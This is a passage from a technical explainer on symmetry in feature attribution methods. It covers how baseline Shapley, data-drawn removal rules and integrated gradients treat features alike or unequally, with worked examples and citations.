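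Now take c = 1 and d = −b_i for each feature. This subtracts the feature's own baseline value from everything, so the new input is x − b and the new baseline is all zeros. The adjusted model adds the baseline values back:

g(y) = f(y + b)

For x_1 + x_2 with the baseline (0, 3), the adjusted model is g(y) = y_1 + y_2 + 3, and the input (5, 5) becomes (5, 2). The scores are still (5, 2), but they no longer look strange, because the shift has moved the asymmetry from the baseline to the input. In the corresponding cost-sharing problem, two agents demand 5 and 2 units at a price of 1 per unit, and there is a fixed cost of 3 that belongs to neither.

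With the product model, some of the asymmetry ends up in the model as well. For the baseline (0, 1), the adjusted model is

g(y) = y_1(y_2 + 1)

and the input (2, 2) becomes (2, 1). This model is not symmetric, since g(1, 0) = 1 and g(0, 1) = 0. Applying the Shapley formula with a baseline of zeros gives (3, 1), as before. A shared baseline causes no such trouble. It shifts every feature by the same amount, so a symmetric model stays symmetric and equal values stay equal.

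A cost-sharing problem also requires that demands aren't negative and that costs never fall as demands rise. The full reduction therefore goes as follows.

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline value is zero. If x_i is below b_i, also reverse the feature's sign by taking c = −1. (The proof in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reverses the sign when x_i itself is negative, but this is a slip. An input of 2 with a baseline of 3 would become −1.)
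2. If the adjusted model g ever falls as a feature rises, find its steepest downward slope in any feature and call the size of that slope k. Let h(y) = k(y_1 + ... + y_d). Neither h nor g + h ever falls as a feature rises, so both can serve as cost functions.
3. By Linearity, the scores for g are the scores for g + h minus the scores for h.

For example, let g(y) = y_1 − 2y_2 at the input (5, 2). The steepest downward slope has size 2, so h(y) = 2y_1 + 2y_2 and g + h = 3y_1. The cost shares are (15, 0) for g + h and (10, 4) for h, and the difference is (5, −4). Subtraction allows attributions to be negative, even though cost shares in this setting can't be. Adding h introduces no new asymmetry, because h has the same slope in every feature. This step requires the model's slopes to have a lower bound, which is the technical condition in the theorem.

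Sun and Sundararajan considered a simpler reduction, which subtracts the cost shares at b from those at x. They rejected it because it describes a change from b down to zero and then up to x, not a change from b to x. In the importer example, the Shapley-Shubik shares are 16/3 for each of the three factors this quarter and 8/3 for each last quarter. Subtracting leaves 8/3 for each, so the amount and the exchange rate each get the same share of the increase as the price, even though only the price changed. The method also violates affine scale invariance, since its result depends on where zero is.

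### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Once attribution reduces to cost sharing, a theorem about Shapley-Shubik becomes a theorem about baseline Shapley. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan suspected that the cost-sharing results would carry over with some modification but did not prove it. With the reduction in hand, Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies the following axioms, apart from minor technical conditions:

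- Linearity
- Sensitivity, which they call Dummy
- Affine scale invariance
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls as feature i rises, then raising x_i never lowers feature i's score
- Symmetry, in the conditional wording

Completeness is part of the problem's definition. When features can take any value on a continuous scale, the more familiar axioms for the Shapley value don't determine a unique method, because infinitely many methods satisfy Linearity, Sensitivity, Completeness and Symmetry. Integrated gradients is one of them, and it has its own uniqueness theorem, which uses a different axiom in place of demand monotonicity.

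The proof uses linearity and affine scale invariance to turn any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. By Friedman and Moulin's theorem, each has only one possible division of costs.

The cost-sharing theorem also shows what Symmetry contributes. As Sun and Sundararajan state it, the other axioms (with continuity near zero as the technical condition) already narrow the choice to "random order methods". Such a method adds the agents one at a time, charges each for the increase in cost it causes, and takes a weighted average of these charges over the possible orders. The rule that always uses the order 1, 2, 3 is one such method, since it puts all the weight on that order. Adding an anonymity axiom leaves only Shapley-Shubik, which gives every order the same weight.

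For x_1x_2 at (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros, always adding feature 1 first gives (0, 4), and always adding it last gives (4, 0). Symmetry excludes both and leaves (2, 2). The axiom therefore prevents a method from favouring a feature through the order in which features are added, though some methods weight the orders unequally on purpose. It doesn't prevent favouritism that comes from the baseline, because the axiom is conditional and doesn't apply when the baseline values differ.

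The theorem therefore determines how to calculate the scores for a given baseline, but not which baseline to choose. For the product model at (2, 2), the same method gives all of the following answers, and each is consistent with every axiom on the list.

| Baseline | Baseline Shapley scores |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| (0, 2) | (4, 0) |

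The ranking of the two features reverses between the baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0), although the model and the input are the same. In the last row, feature 2 scores zero because its baseline value equals its input value, so replacing one with the other changes nothing.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the explanation deals only with what the applicant could do differently. But someone has to choose the baseline, and everyone who reads the scores has to keep it in mind. They also acknowledge that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than the others. In that case, one alternative is to draw many baselines at random from a distribution and average the scores.

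## What happens when removed features are replaced by values drawn from data?

Averaging over many baselines drawn from a dataset does not make a method symmetric, because the columns of a dataset can differ just as the entries of a baseline can.

The starting point is a reference distribution, which describes random complete inputs X = (X_1, ..., X_d). In practice this usually means picking a row of the dataset at random. Let T be the set of removed features and K the set of features kept. There are three common removal rules:

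- **Joint draws**, often called marginal removal: P_T f(x) = E[f(x_K, X_T)]. Pick one row and copy its values for all the features in T.
- **Independent draws**: P_T f(x) = E[f(x_K, X′_T)], where each entry of X′ comes from its own separately chosen row.
- **Conditional removal**: P_T f(x) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]. Use only rows that agree with x on every feature kept.

Suppose we keep a loan applicant's debt and remove age and income. With joint draws, both replacement values come from the same random person. With independent draws, they come from two different people, so a teenager's age might be combined with an executive's salary. With conditional removal, both come from someone with the same debt as the applicant.

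*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats removal as averaging the model's output over a distribution of replacement values. A single baseline is the special case where the distribution has only one possible value. If the features are independent of one another, all three rules above give the same result. Otherwise they can produce different Shapley values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of rule as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

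All three rules are in use. The original definition of SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method, uses conditional removal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP's inventors approximated this with joint draws because conditional expectations are hard to compute. The Quantitative Input Influence (QII) method uses independent draws.

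### Symmetric features with different data

Example C.2 in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* uses the model f(x) = x_1 + x_2. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and feature 2 equals 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise. The features are independent, so the three rules give the same result.

At the input (2, 2), the features are symmetric and have equal values. On average, feature 1 equals 1 + p. Keeping its actual value of 2 therefore raises the expected output by 1 − p, whether or not we also keep feature 2. The Shapley scores are

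(1 − p, 1 − q).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Feature 2 scores five times as much as feature 1 only because a value of 2 is less common in feature 2's column. For this model, drawing values from the data gives the same scores as using the column averages, (1.9, 1.5), as a single baseline, so the unequal-baseline problem recurs.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone who reads these scores will think the model treats the two features differently. Janzing and colleagues don't consider the result a problem. The scores explain why the prediction differs from its average, and a value contributes more to that difference the further it is from its own average, and nothing if it equals that average. As with a single baseline, the disagreement is about whether the reference distribution is part of the question or part of the method used to answer it.

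The same thing happens when features interact and depend on each other. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company whose model outputs 1 for applicants who are both male and good at lifting, and 0 for everyone else. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, both features equal 1, and the model treats them symmetrically.

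| Features kept | Joint draws | Independent draws | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Male | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley scores (male, lifter)** | (0.05, 0.45) | (0.075, 0.475) | (0.028, 0.472) |

Under every rule, lifting ability scores at least six times as much as being male. Since 90% of the applicants are men, replacing this man's sex with a random applicant's rarely changes the output. Only half of the applicants lift well, so replacing his lifting ability often changes the output from 1 to 0.

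Merrick and Taly also try ignoring the data and drawing each feature uniformly from its possible values. Both features then score 0.375. But they warn that uniform draws can include enough unrealistic inputs to hide relevant patterns in the model's behaviour.

### Identical columns are not enough

These examples suggest that a method would be anonymous if every column had the same distribution. Gevaert and Saeys state that marginal removal is anonymous if and only if all the features have identical marginal distributions. A feature's marginal distribution is the distribution of values in its own column, ignoring the other columns.

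Features i and j must have identical marginals for the method to treat them symmetrically. If their columns have different distributions, some function g has a different average in each. When the model is g(x_i) and we remove feature i, the output is the average of g over column i in the original order, but over column j after we swap the two features.

They are not sufficient for joint draws, however. Let X_1 be a fair coin that lands on +1 or −1, let X_2 always equal X_1, and let X_3 be a separate fair coin. All three columns have the same distribution. Now compare two models at the input (1, 1, 1):

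f(x) = x_1x_2 and h(x) = x_1x_3.

Swapping features 2 and 3 turns f into h and leaves the input unchanged, so anonymity requires the scores for h to match the scores for f, with those of features 2 and 3 swapped.

| Features kept | Output of f under joint draws | Output of h under joint draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
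| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley scores** | (0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |

When we draw features 1 and 2 from the same row, they always match, so their product is 1 even when no features are kept. The prediction of f therefore equals its average, and there is no difference to divide among the features. Features 1 and 3 match only half the time, so the average of h is 0 and there is a difference of 1 to divide. The coalition games differ because the data link features 1 and 2 but not features 1 and 3.

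Drawing the removed features independently breaks the link between features 1 and 2, and the scores become (1/2, 1/2, 0) for f and (1/2, 0, 1/2) for h, as anonymity requires. Under conditional removal, the scores are (0, 0, 0) for f and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) for h. The model h ignores feature 2, but knowing feature 2 reveals feature 1, so the two share credit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that conditional Shapley values tend to share credit between correlated features in this way.

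Under joint draws, functional symmetry can fail even when the features have identical marginals. Adding x_2x_3 to f gives the model x_2(x_1 + x_3), which is symmetric in features 1 and 3. By Linearity, its scores at (1, 1, 1) are (0, 0, 0) + (0, 1/2, 1/2) = (0, 1/2, 1/2). Features 1 and 3 therefore score 0 and 1/2, although they have the same role in the model, the same input value and the same marginal distribution.

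Gevaert and Saeys's condition is therefore correct for independent draws. With joint draws, it is too weak for Shapley values but enough for single-feature occlusion, which removes only one feature at a time and so never uses the relationship between two replacement values.

### The condition that works

A distribution is exchangeable if permuting its variables leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Independent columns with identical marginals are exchangeable, but exchangeable columns can also be dependent. The three coins above would be exchangeable if they always matched one another. The columns in the first example are not exchangeable because (X_1, X_2) has a different joint distribution from (X_1, X_3).

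For joint draws, exchangeability plays the same role as the condition πb = b for a baseline. After a relabelling by π, the feature π(i) receives X_i as its replacement, where before it would have received X_π(i). Under an exchangeable distribution, these two sets of replacement values have the same joint distribution for any group of removed features, so the average output is the same:

P_T(πf)(πx) = P_πT f(x).

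Conditional removal needs one more step, because the kept features also affect which replacement values we use:

1. After the relabelling, removing positions T gives E[(πf)(X) | X_i = x_π(i) for every i not in T].
2. Let Y be X with its entries put back in the original feature order, so that X = πY. Then (πf)(X) = f(Y), and the condition becomes Y_j = x_j for every feature j outside πT.
3. Y is just a permutation of X, so exchangeability gives it the same distribution as X. Replacing Y with X turns the expression into E[f(X) | X_j = x_j for every j outside πT], which is P_πT f(x).

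Both removal operators are therefore anonymous when the reference distribution is exchangeable. By Gevaert and Saeys's Propositions 39 and 53, Shapley values and single-feature occlusion built on them are anonymous too. (For conditional removal, this assumes that the conditional expectations are well defined.)

For Shapley values, exchangeability is also necessary under both rules. The scores always add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. Relabelling doesn't change the prediction f(x), so if each score moves with its feature, the average output must stay the same as well:

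E[(πf)(X)] = E[f(X)].

If this holds for every model and every permutation, the distribution is exchangeable. In the coin example it fails because the average of x_1x_2 is 1 and the average of x_1x_3 is 0.

Functional symmetry requires less of the baseline distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi note that averaging over random baselines satisfies Symmetry if the distribution is symmetric in the features that the model treats symmetrically. Two such features meet this condition if swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution unchanged, however different the other columns are.

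### Why real tables fail

Exchangeability is a demanding condition for a real dataset. Every column must have the same distribution, every pair of columns must have the same joint distribution, and so on for larger groups. Age, income and debt don't have the same distribution, because their units and ranges differ. Rescaling can give them the same average and spread, but it can't give a yes-or-no column the same distribution as a column of incomes.

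Even if all the columns had identical distributions, their relationships would usually differ. Income might be strongly correlated with debt and only weakly with age, whereas exchangeability requires all pairs to have the same correlation. The pixels in an image are not exchangeable either. Neighbouring pixels tend to have more similar colours than distant ones, so shuffling the pixels changes the joint distribution.

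Conditional removal can fail completely if the input's columns are reordered but the reference data's columns are not. For example, if an income of 30,000 moves to the first column, where the reference data still have ages, keeping income means averaging over people aged 30,000, and the data contain none.

Software can avoid such mismatches by reordering the reference data together with the model and the input. Each feature then keeps its score under all three rules, but unequal scores remain unequal, as they do when a baseline moves with its features. In the hiring example, lifting would still score 0.45 and being male 0.05.

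### Equal scores for unequal features

So far, features that the model treats alike have received different scores. Conditional removal can also give the same score to features that the model treats differently. Merrick and Taly apply it to the same applicants as before, but with a second hiring model that accepts every man and rejects every woman. For a man who lifts well, being male and lifting well both score 0.05, although the model ignores lifting. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict that the model will accept him. Someone checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that the model gives sex and lifting ability equal weight.

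A more extreme version occurs when the data are sparse. The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to find all the rows that match the input on the features kept and average their predictions. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, write this as

P_T f(x) ≈ (sum of f over the matching rows) / (number of matching rows).

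Suppose the input is a row of the dataset and shares no values with any other row. This is likely when features are continuous, such as incomes recorded to the penny. Keeping any single feature then rules out every other row, so the estimate changes from the average prediction to f(x) and stays there as more features are kept.

In each order of entry, the first feature therefore gets the whole difference and the rest get zero. Each of the d features comes first in the same number of orders, so every feature scores

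(f(x) − average prediction) / d.

If a borrower's predicted probability of default is 0.8 and the average is 0.2, then age, income and debt each score 0.2, even if the model uses only debt.

Sundararajan and Najmi observed this sensitivity in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model was linear and used only three of its ten features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical, including those for body mass index, which the model used heavily, and sex, which it did not use. Counting rows as matches when their values are close to the input's, rather than identical, reduces the problem. But the scores then depend on the threshold for closeness, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose it.

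Training a second model to predict the output from whichever features remain doesn't necessarily help either. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible fit to the training data is exactly the matching-rows estimate. A flexible enough second model will therefore approach the same equal scores as its fit improves, although strong regularisation may prevent this by limiting how closely the model can fit the data.

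At an input with unique values, the matching-rows method gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. It therefore passes any check that symmetric features with equal values get equal scores, but those equal scores are not evidence that the method treats features equally.

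## Do integrated gradients treat features symmetrically?

Integrated gradients treat features symmetrically if every feature has the same baseline value. The method moves all the features gradually from their baseline values to their input values and records how much each one changes the model's output along the way. It never removes a feature, so the proof differs from the one for occlusion and baseline Shapley.

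Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for neural networks. The score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(b + t(x − b)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point b + t(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x. The partial derivative ∂_i f is the rate at which the model's output changes as feature i increases and the other features stay fixed. The integral averages this rate along the line. A feature's score is therefore this average rate times the feature's change from baseline to input, x_i − b_i, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).

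### Why the removal framework doesn't cover it

When a method replaces features with baseline values, the model receives only inputs in which each feature has either its value in x or its value in b. With two features, there are four such inputs, at the corners of a rectangle. Integrated gradients instead uses points along the diagonal from b to x. For an image with a black baseline, these points are dimmer versions of the whole image, whereas baseline Shapley uses images that mix original pixels with black ones.

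Gevaert and Saeys's formula can't reproduce integrated gradients by combining predictions at the corners with any weights. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the models x_1x_2 and x_1x_2² both output 1 at the input and 0 at the other three corners, so any method that uses only those four outputs gives them identical scores. Integrated gradients instead uses the slopes along the diagonal, where both features equal t, and integrates them from t = 0 to t = 1. The slopes of x_1x_2 are t and t, which give scores of (1/2, 1/2), while the slopes of x_1x_2² are t² and 2t², which give (1/3, 2/3).

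Anonymity must therefore be proved separately. Suppose that the baseline is shared, so that πb = b, and that the model's slopes exist along the line from the baseline to the input.

1. After a relabelling by π, the line runs from b to πx. Since πb = b, each point on it is the old point with its entries reordered: b + t(πx − b) = π(b + t(x − b)).
2. At such a point, the slope of πf in position i equals the slope of f in feature π(i) at the old point, because the same feature is moving and no prediction has changed.
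3. The feature also moves the same distance, since (πx)_i − b_i = x_π(i) − b_π(i).

Multiplying the average slope by the distance shows that position i now has the score that feature π(i) had before, which is functional anonymity.

The argument holds at each value of t separately, so it also covers the approximation that software uses, which averages the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the true integral. For x_1x_2 at (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros, their formula with 20 points gives each feature 2.1 instead of 2, so the total is 5% too high but the scores are still equal.

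Integrated gradients violate anonymity when the baseline values are unequal, as must any method that satisfies Completeness and Sensitivity. The product model, whose two features are symmetric, gives an example. With the baseline (0, 1) and the input (2, 2), the line between them passes through the points (2t, 1 + t). Feature 1 changes by 2 with an average slope of 1.5, so it scores 3. Feature 2 changes by 1 with an average slope of 1, so it scores 1.

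| Baseline | Occlusion | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The last two columns match because the model is a product. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any baseline, the two methods agree on products of distinct features and on additive models with differentiable terms.

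If each feature j switches from its baseline b_j to its actual value x_j at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, the features switch in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. When feature i switches at time t, each other feature j has already switched with probability t, so its average value is b_j + t(x_j − b_j), which is its position at t on the straight line used by integrated gradients. In a product of distinct features, the slope in feature i is the product of the other features, and because they switch independently, its average depends only on their average values. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value therefore have the same average slope, which is why they agree on products.

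In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) use this agreement to replace a Shapley method, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of features, with an integrated-gradients version whose computation grows only linearly. The two methods give nearly the same results because the function they explain is close to a sum of such products over most of its domain. On a physics problem with 16 features, the integrated-gradients version performed almost as well as the Shapley method.

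### Does symmetry require a straight line?

A path method can take any route γ(t) from the baseline to the input. It scores feature i by adding up the feature's slope times its movement along the route:

∫₀¹ ∂_i f(γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show how the path affects the scores using the model x_1x_2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If we plot the path in a square with feature 1 on the horizontal axis, feature 1's score is the area under the path and feature 2's score is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature a score of 1/2. A path that moves feature 1 all the way and then feature 2 has no area under it, so the scores are (0, 1). Following the edges of the square this way is equivalent to adding features in a fixed order, and baseline Shapley averages the scores from such paths over all n! orders.

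Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that satisfies their symmetry-preserving axiom (Theorem 1). This axiom is the conditional version of Symmetry, so it covers only features that share both an input value and a baseline value.

The proof takes a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Suppose feature i has a larger value than feature j on some stretch of the path. We can build a symmetric model whose output changes only on that stretch, where it behaves like the product of the two features. The slope of a product with respect to one feature is the value of the other, so feature i has the lower slope throughout the stretch and gets the lower score, which violates the axiom. All features must therefore be equal at every point on the path, so the path is the diagonal.

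That reasoning works for zeros and ones, apart from a slip in how the proof defines the model. But a path method can use a different path for every combination of baseline and input. If two features start or finish at different values, the axiom does not restrict how they change between those values.

Lerma and Lucas used this gap to refute the theorem in 2021. For two features, they add a bend to the straight line whose size is proportional to

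(b_1 − b_2)² + (x_1 − x_2)².

The bend vanishes when the features have equal baselines and equal inputs, which is the only case the axiom covers. In other cases the path can curve, so the method differs from integrated gradients. The paths are monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction, only when the bend is small enough, although Lerma and Lucas describe them as monotone. On the path from (0, 0) to (5, 1), feature 1 first falls below zero. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines in practice.

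Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave a counterexample that is always monotone. For two features with values between 0 and 1, their path is

γ_i(t) = b_i + (x_i − b_i) · t^((x_i − b_i)²).

Two features with the same baseline and input values have the same exponent, so their values stay equal along the path. If two features differ in the distance between baseline and input, the one with the shorter distance is a larger fraction of the way to its input value at every point between the endpoints.

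This curved path also gives an anonymous method when the baseline is shared. Each coordinate follows the same formula and depends only on that feature's own x_i and b_i, so reordering the features just reorders the coordinates of the path. The rest of the earlier proof does not depend on the path being straight.

For example, take x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1/2) with a baseline of zeros. The path is (t, ½t^(1/4)), and the scores are

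- feature 1: ∫₀¹ ½t^(1/4) dt = 0.4
- feature 2: ∫₀¹ t · ⅛t^(−3/4) dt = 0.1

If the features swap places, the scores become (0.1, 0.4), as anonymity requires. Integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.25) in both cases. So two anonymous methods can give different scores for the same prediction even when they use the same shared baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom. If a model is symmetric in two features, then swapping their values in both the input and the baseline must swap their scores. This applies the test that moves the baseline along with the features to symmetric models, but it isn't enough either. Their counterexample is a method that follows the straight line from baseline to input except in two cases. From (1, 0) to (2, 1) it moves feature 1 first, and in the mirror image of that case it moves feature 2 first. For the model x_1x_2, its scores from (1, 0) to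 (2, 1) are (0, 2), while integrated gradients gives (0.5, 1.5).

Affine scale invariance, the axiom that changing a feature's units must not change the scores, restores uniqueness. The curved path violates this axiom because its exponent depends on the units. In the example above, suppose we measure feature 2 in units half the size. Its value becomes 1, the adjusted model becomes y_1y_2/2, and both features are now the same distance from their baselines. The path is therefore straight, and the scores change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25) although the prediction is unchanged.

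Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both the symmetry-preserving axiom and affine scale invariance. Symmetry forces the path from all zeros to all ones to be the diagonal. Affine scale invariance lets us rescale any other baseline b and input x to zeros and ones, and reversing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from b to x. A feature that equals its baseline value stays constant along the path. In the journal version, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) corrected a step in the proof where they had assumed that features move at a constant speed.

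The restored theorem applies only to methods that follow a single path. Baseline Shapley, which averages over many paths, satisfies both axioms too.

### The cube and the minimum

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can disagree on symmetric models. Two examples, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zeros, are the cube of x_1 + x_2 and the smaller of x_1 and x_2.

| Features kept | (x_1 + x_2)³ | min(x_1, x_2) |
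|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 125 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 216 | 1 |
| **Baseline Shapley** | (170, 46) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **Integrated gradients** | (180, 36) | (0, 1) |

For the cube, feature 1 adds 125 if it enters first and 215 if it enters second, which averages 170. Feature 2 adds 1 if it enters first and 91 if it enters second, which averages 46. Along the straight line (5t, t), the slope for both features is 3(6t)² = 108t², which averages 36. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance each feature moves, 5 and 1, and so attributes 180 to feature 1 and 36 to feature 2.

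For the minimum, each feature adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, so baseline Shapley gives each 0.5. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to feature 2, because feature 2 is always the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the output rises only with feature 2.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives different baseline Shapley scores for the minimum, (2.5, −1.5), and interprets them as feature 1 pulling the minimum up while feature 2 pulls it down. These scores don't follow from the paper's own definition, because neither feature ever lowers the output when it enters. They do follow if we leave an absent feature out of the minimum instead of setting it to 0. Feature 1 alone would then be worth 5, feature 2 alone 1, and both together 1:

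- feature 1: ½(5 + 0) = 2.5
- feature 2: ½(1 − 4) = −1.5

Sundararajan and colleagues had used the same model in 2017 with the input (1, 3) and correctly reported 1/2 for each feature.

Both methods are anonymous here, so changing the input to (1, 5) would swap each method's scores. The methods differ in how they compare features with different values, which symmetry does not determine. Integrated gradients satisfies Proportionality: if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the feature values. Its scores for the cube, 180 and 36, are in the ratio 5 to 1, like the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies Proportionality, Linearity, Completeness, affine scale invariance and a condition that forbids negative scores when moving a feature towards its input value can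 never lower the output. None of these is a symmetry axiom. They concede that Proportionality is easier to justify for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model.

Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which integrated gradients violates for the minimum function. At (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Raising feature 1 to 5 changes the scores to (0, 3), so feature 1's score falls to 0 even though raising it never lowers the output. For the same change, the baseline Shapley scores rise from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5).

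The symmetry guarantee for integrated gradients also has a gap when the function is the minimum of two features. At (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros, the features are equal all along the line from the baseline to the input, and the minimum has no partial derivative with respect to either feature at such points. The scores are therefore undefined, even though this is the kind of case functional symmetry is meant to cover.

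Software will usually return an answer anyway. A neural network can compute the minimum as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Programs commonly set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives scores of (2, 0). If the network computes the same function as x_2 − ReLU(x_2 − x_1), the scores are (0, 2). Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation to it, removes this asymmetry. The slope of softplus at zero is 1/2 however closely it approximates ReLU, so both features score 1.

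### From the corners to the diagonal

Integrated gradients is a limiting case of the Shapley value, although the two methods follow different paths. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* explains the connection by splitting each feature into m micro-features, each of which moves the feature 1/m of the way from its baseline to its input value. We treat the micro-features as players, calculate their Shapley values, and add up the values for each original feature. As m grows, these sums approach the integrated gradients scores.

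With m = 1, this is baseline Shapley. With m = 2, each feature moves in two half-steps, and the half-steps of different features can alternate. As m grows, a random order of the micro-features traces a path of smaller steps that stays closer to the diagonal. If the model is smooth, the scores approach those of integrated gradients.

For the cube at (5, 1), the scores work out to

(180 − 10/m, 36 + 10/m).

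The attributions go from (170, 46) with whole features to (175, 41) with halves and (179, 37) with tenths. Every method in this sequence treats the features alike by splitting each into the same number of parts, so every one is anonymous when the features share a baseline value.

### Moving features in groups

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, give another connection between baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. Their Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley method randomly orders the features and divides them into groups of a chosen size. It moves one group at a time from baseline to input, changing all the features in the group together along a straight line, and averages the scores over all orders. Groups of one feature give baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the features gives integrated gradients.

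An intermediate group size needs at least three features. Suppose the model is (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^3, the input is (5, 1, 0) and the baseline is all zeros. With groups of two, the first group is equally likely to be features 1 and 2, features 1 and 3, or features 2 and 3. The scores for features 1 and 2 are (180, 36), (125, 91) and (215, 1) respectively, and we average these three pairs.

| Group size | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
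|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 46 | 0 |
| 2 | 173.3 | 42.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 36 | 0 |

Schut and colleagues prove that their method satisfies the symmetry-preserving axiom, affine scale invariance and six other axioms for every group size. When all features share the same baseline value, the method is also fully anonymous, because it gives every order equal weight and treats features within a group alike.

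The exact calculation is infeasible for images, since even a 28 × 28 pixel image has about 3.2 × 10^1930 possible orders. The Monte Carlo version in the paper's title samples some orders at random and, for each group, measures the slopes at one random point on the line. Its scores are correct on average, but a finite sample can treat symmetric features unequally. For x_1x_2 with groups of one, a single sampled order gives the same unequal scores as the fixed-order rule, and the scores even out only when averaged over many orders.

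Moving features in larger groups is much faster. For a Vision Transformer, a large image classifier, one sampled order took 6,064 seconds when features moved one at a time and 0.28 seconds when they moved in eight groups. On a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, eight groups still came very close to baseline Shapley after 10,000 samples, but a single group, which estimates integrated gradients, was further from it than a map of all zeros.

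The two methods can be much closer on tabular data. Feng and colleagues fitted neural networks to simulated tables and found only modest differences between the methods' results. They recommend choosing whichever method is more convenient, and favour baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees, whose outputs change in steps rather than smoothly.

Schut and colleagues used a deletion test to judge which scores are better. The test replaces an image's features with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and averages the network's output for the predicted class along the way. A lower average means that the method ranked the features that most affect the network's output highest.

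| Network | Eight groups | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Small clothing classifier | 0.057 | 0.216 |
| ResNet50 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.023 | 0.118 |

The grouped method also had the lowest average of all the methods Schut and colleagues tried. But this comparison used the same all-zero baseline to calculate the scores and to delete the features, which probably helps a method that works by switching features to that baseline. When they calculated ResNet50's scores with a black baseline and deleted features by turning them white, integrated gradients did better, with 0.080 against 0.183.

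They also applied both methods to a photograph of a toucan with five baselines: black, white, all zeros after the network's usual rescaling of its inputs, random noise, and a blurred copy of the photograph. The network gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% on all five, so each could count as neutral, but both methods produced visibly different maps for each baseline.

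## Is the same baseline value for every feature a sensible choice?

A shared baseline replaces every feature with the same number, but that number can mean different things for different features. An age of zero describes a newborn, while an income of zero describes anyone without earnings. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. If a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, setting blood sugar to zero represents a fatal condition rather than a missing measurement.

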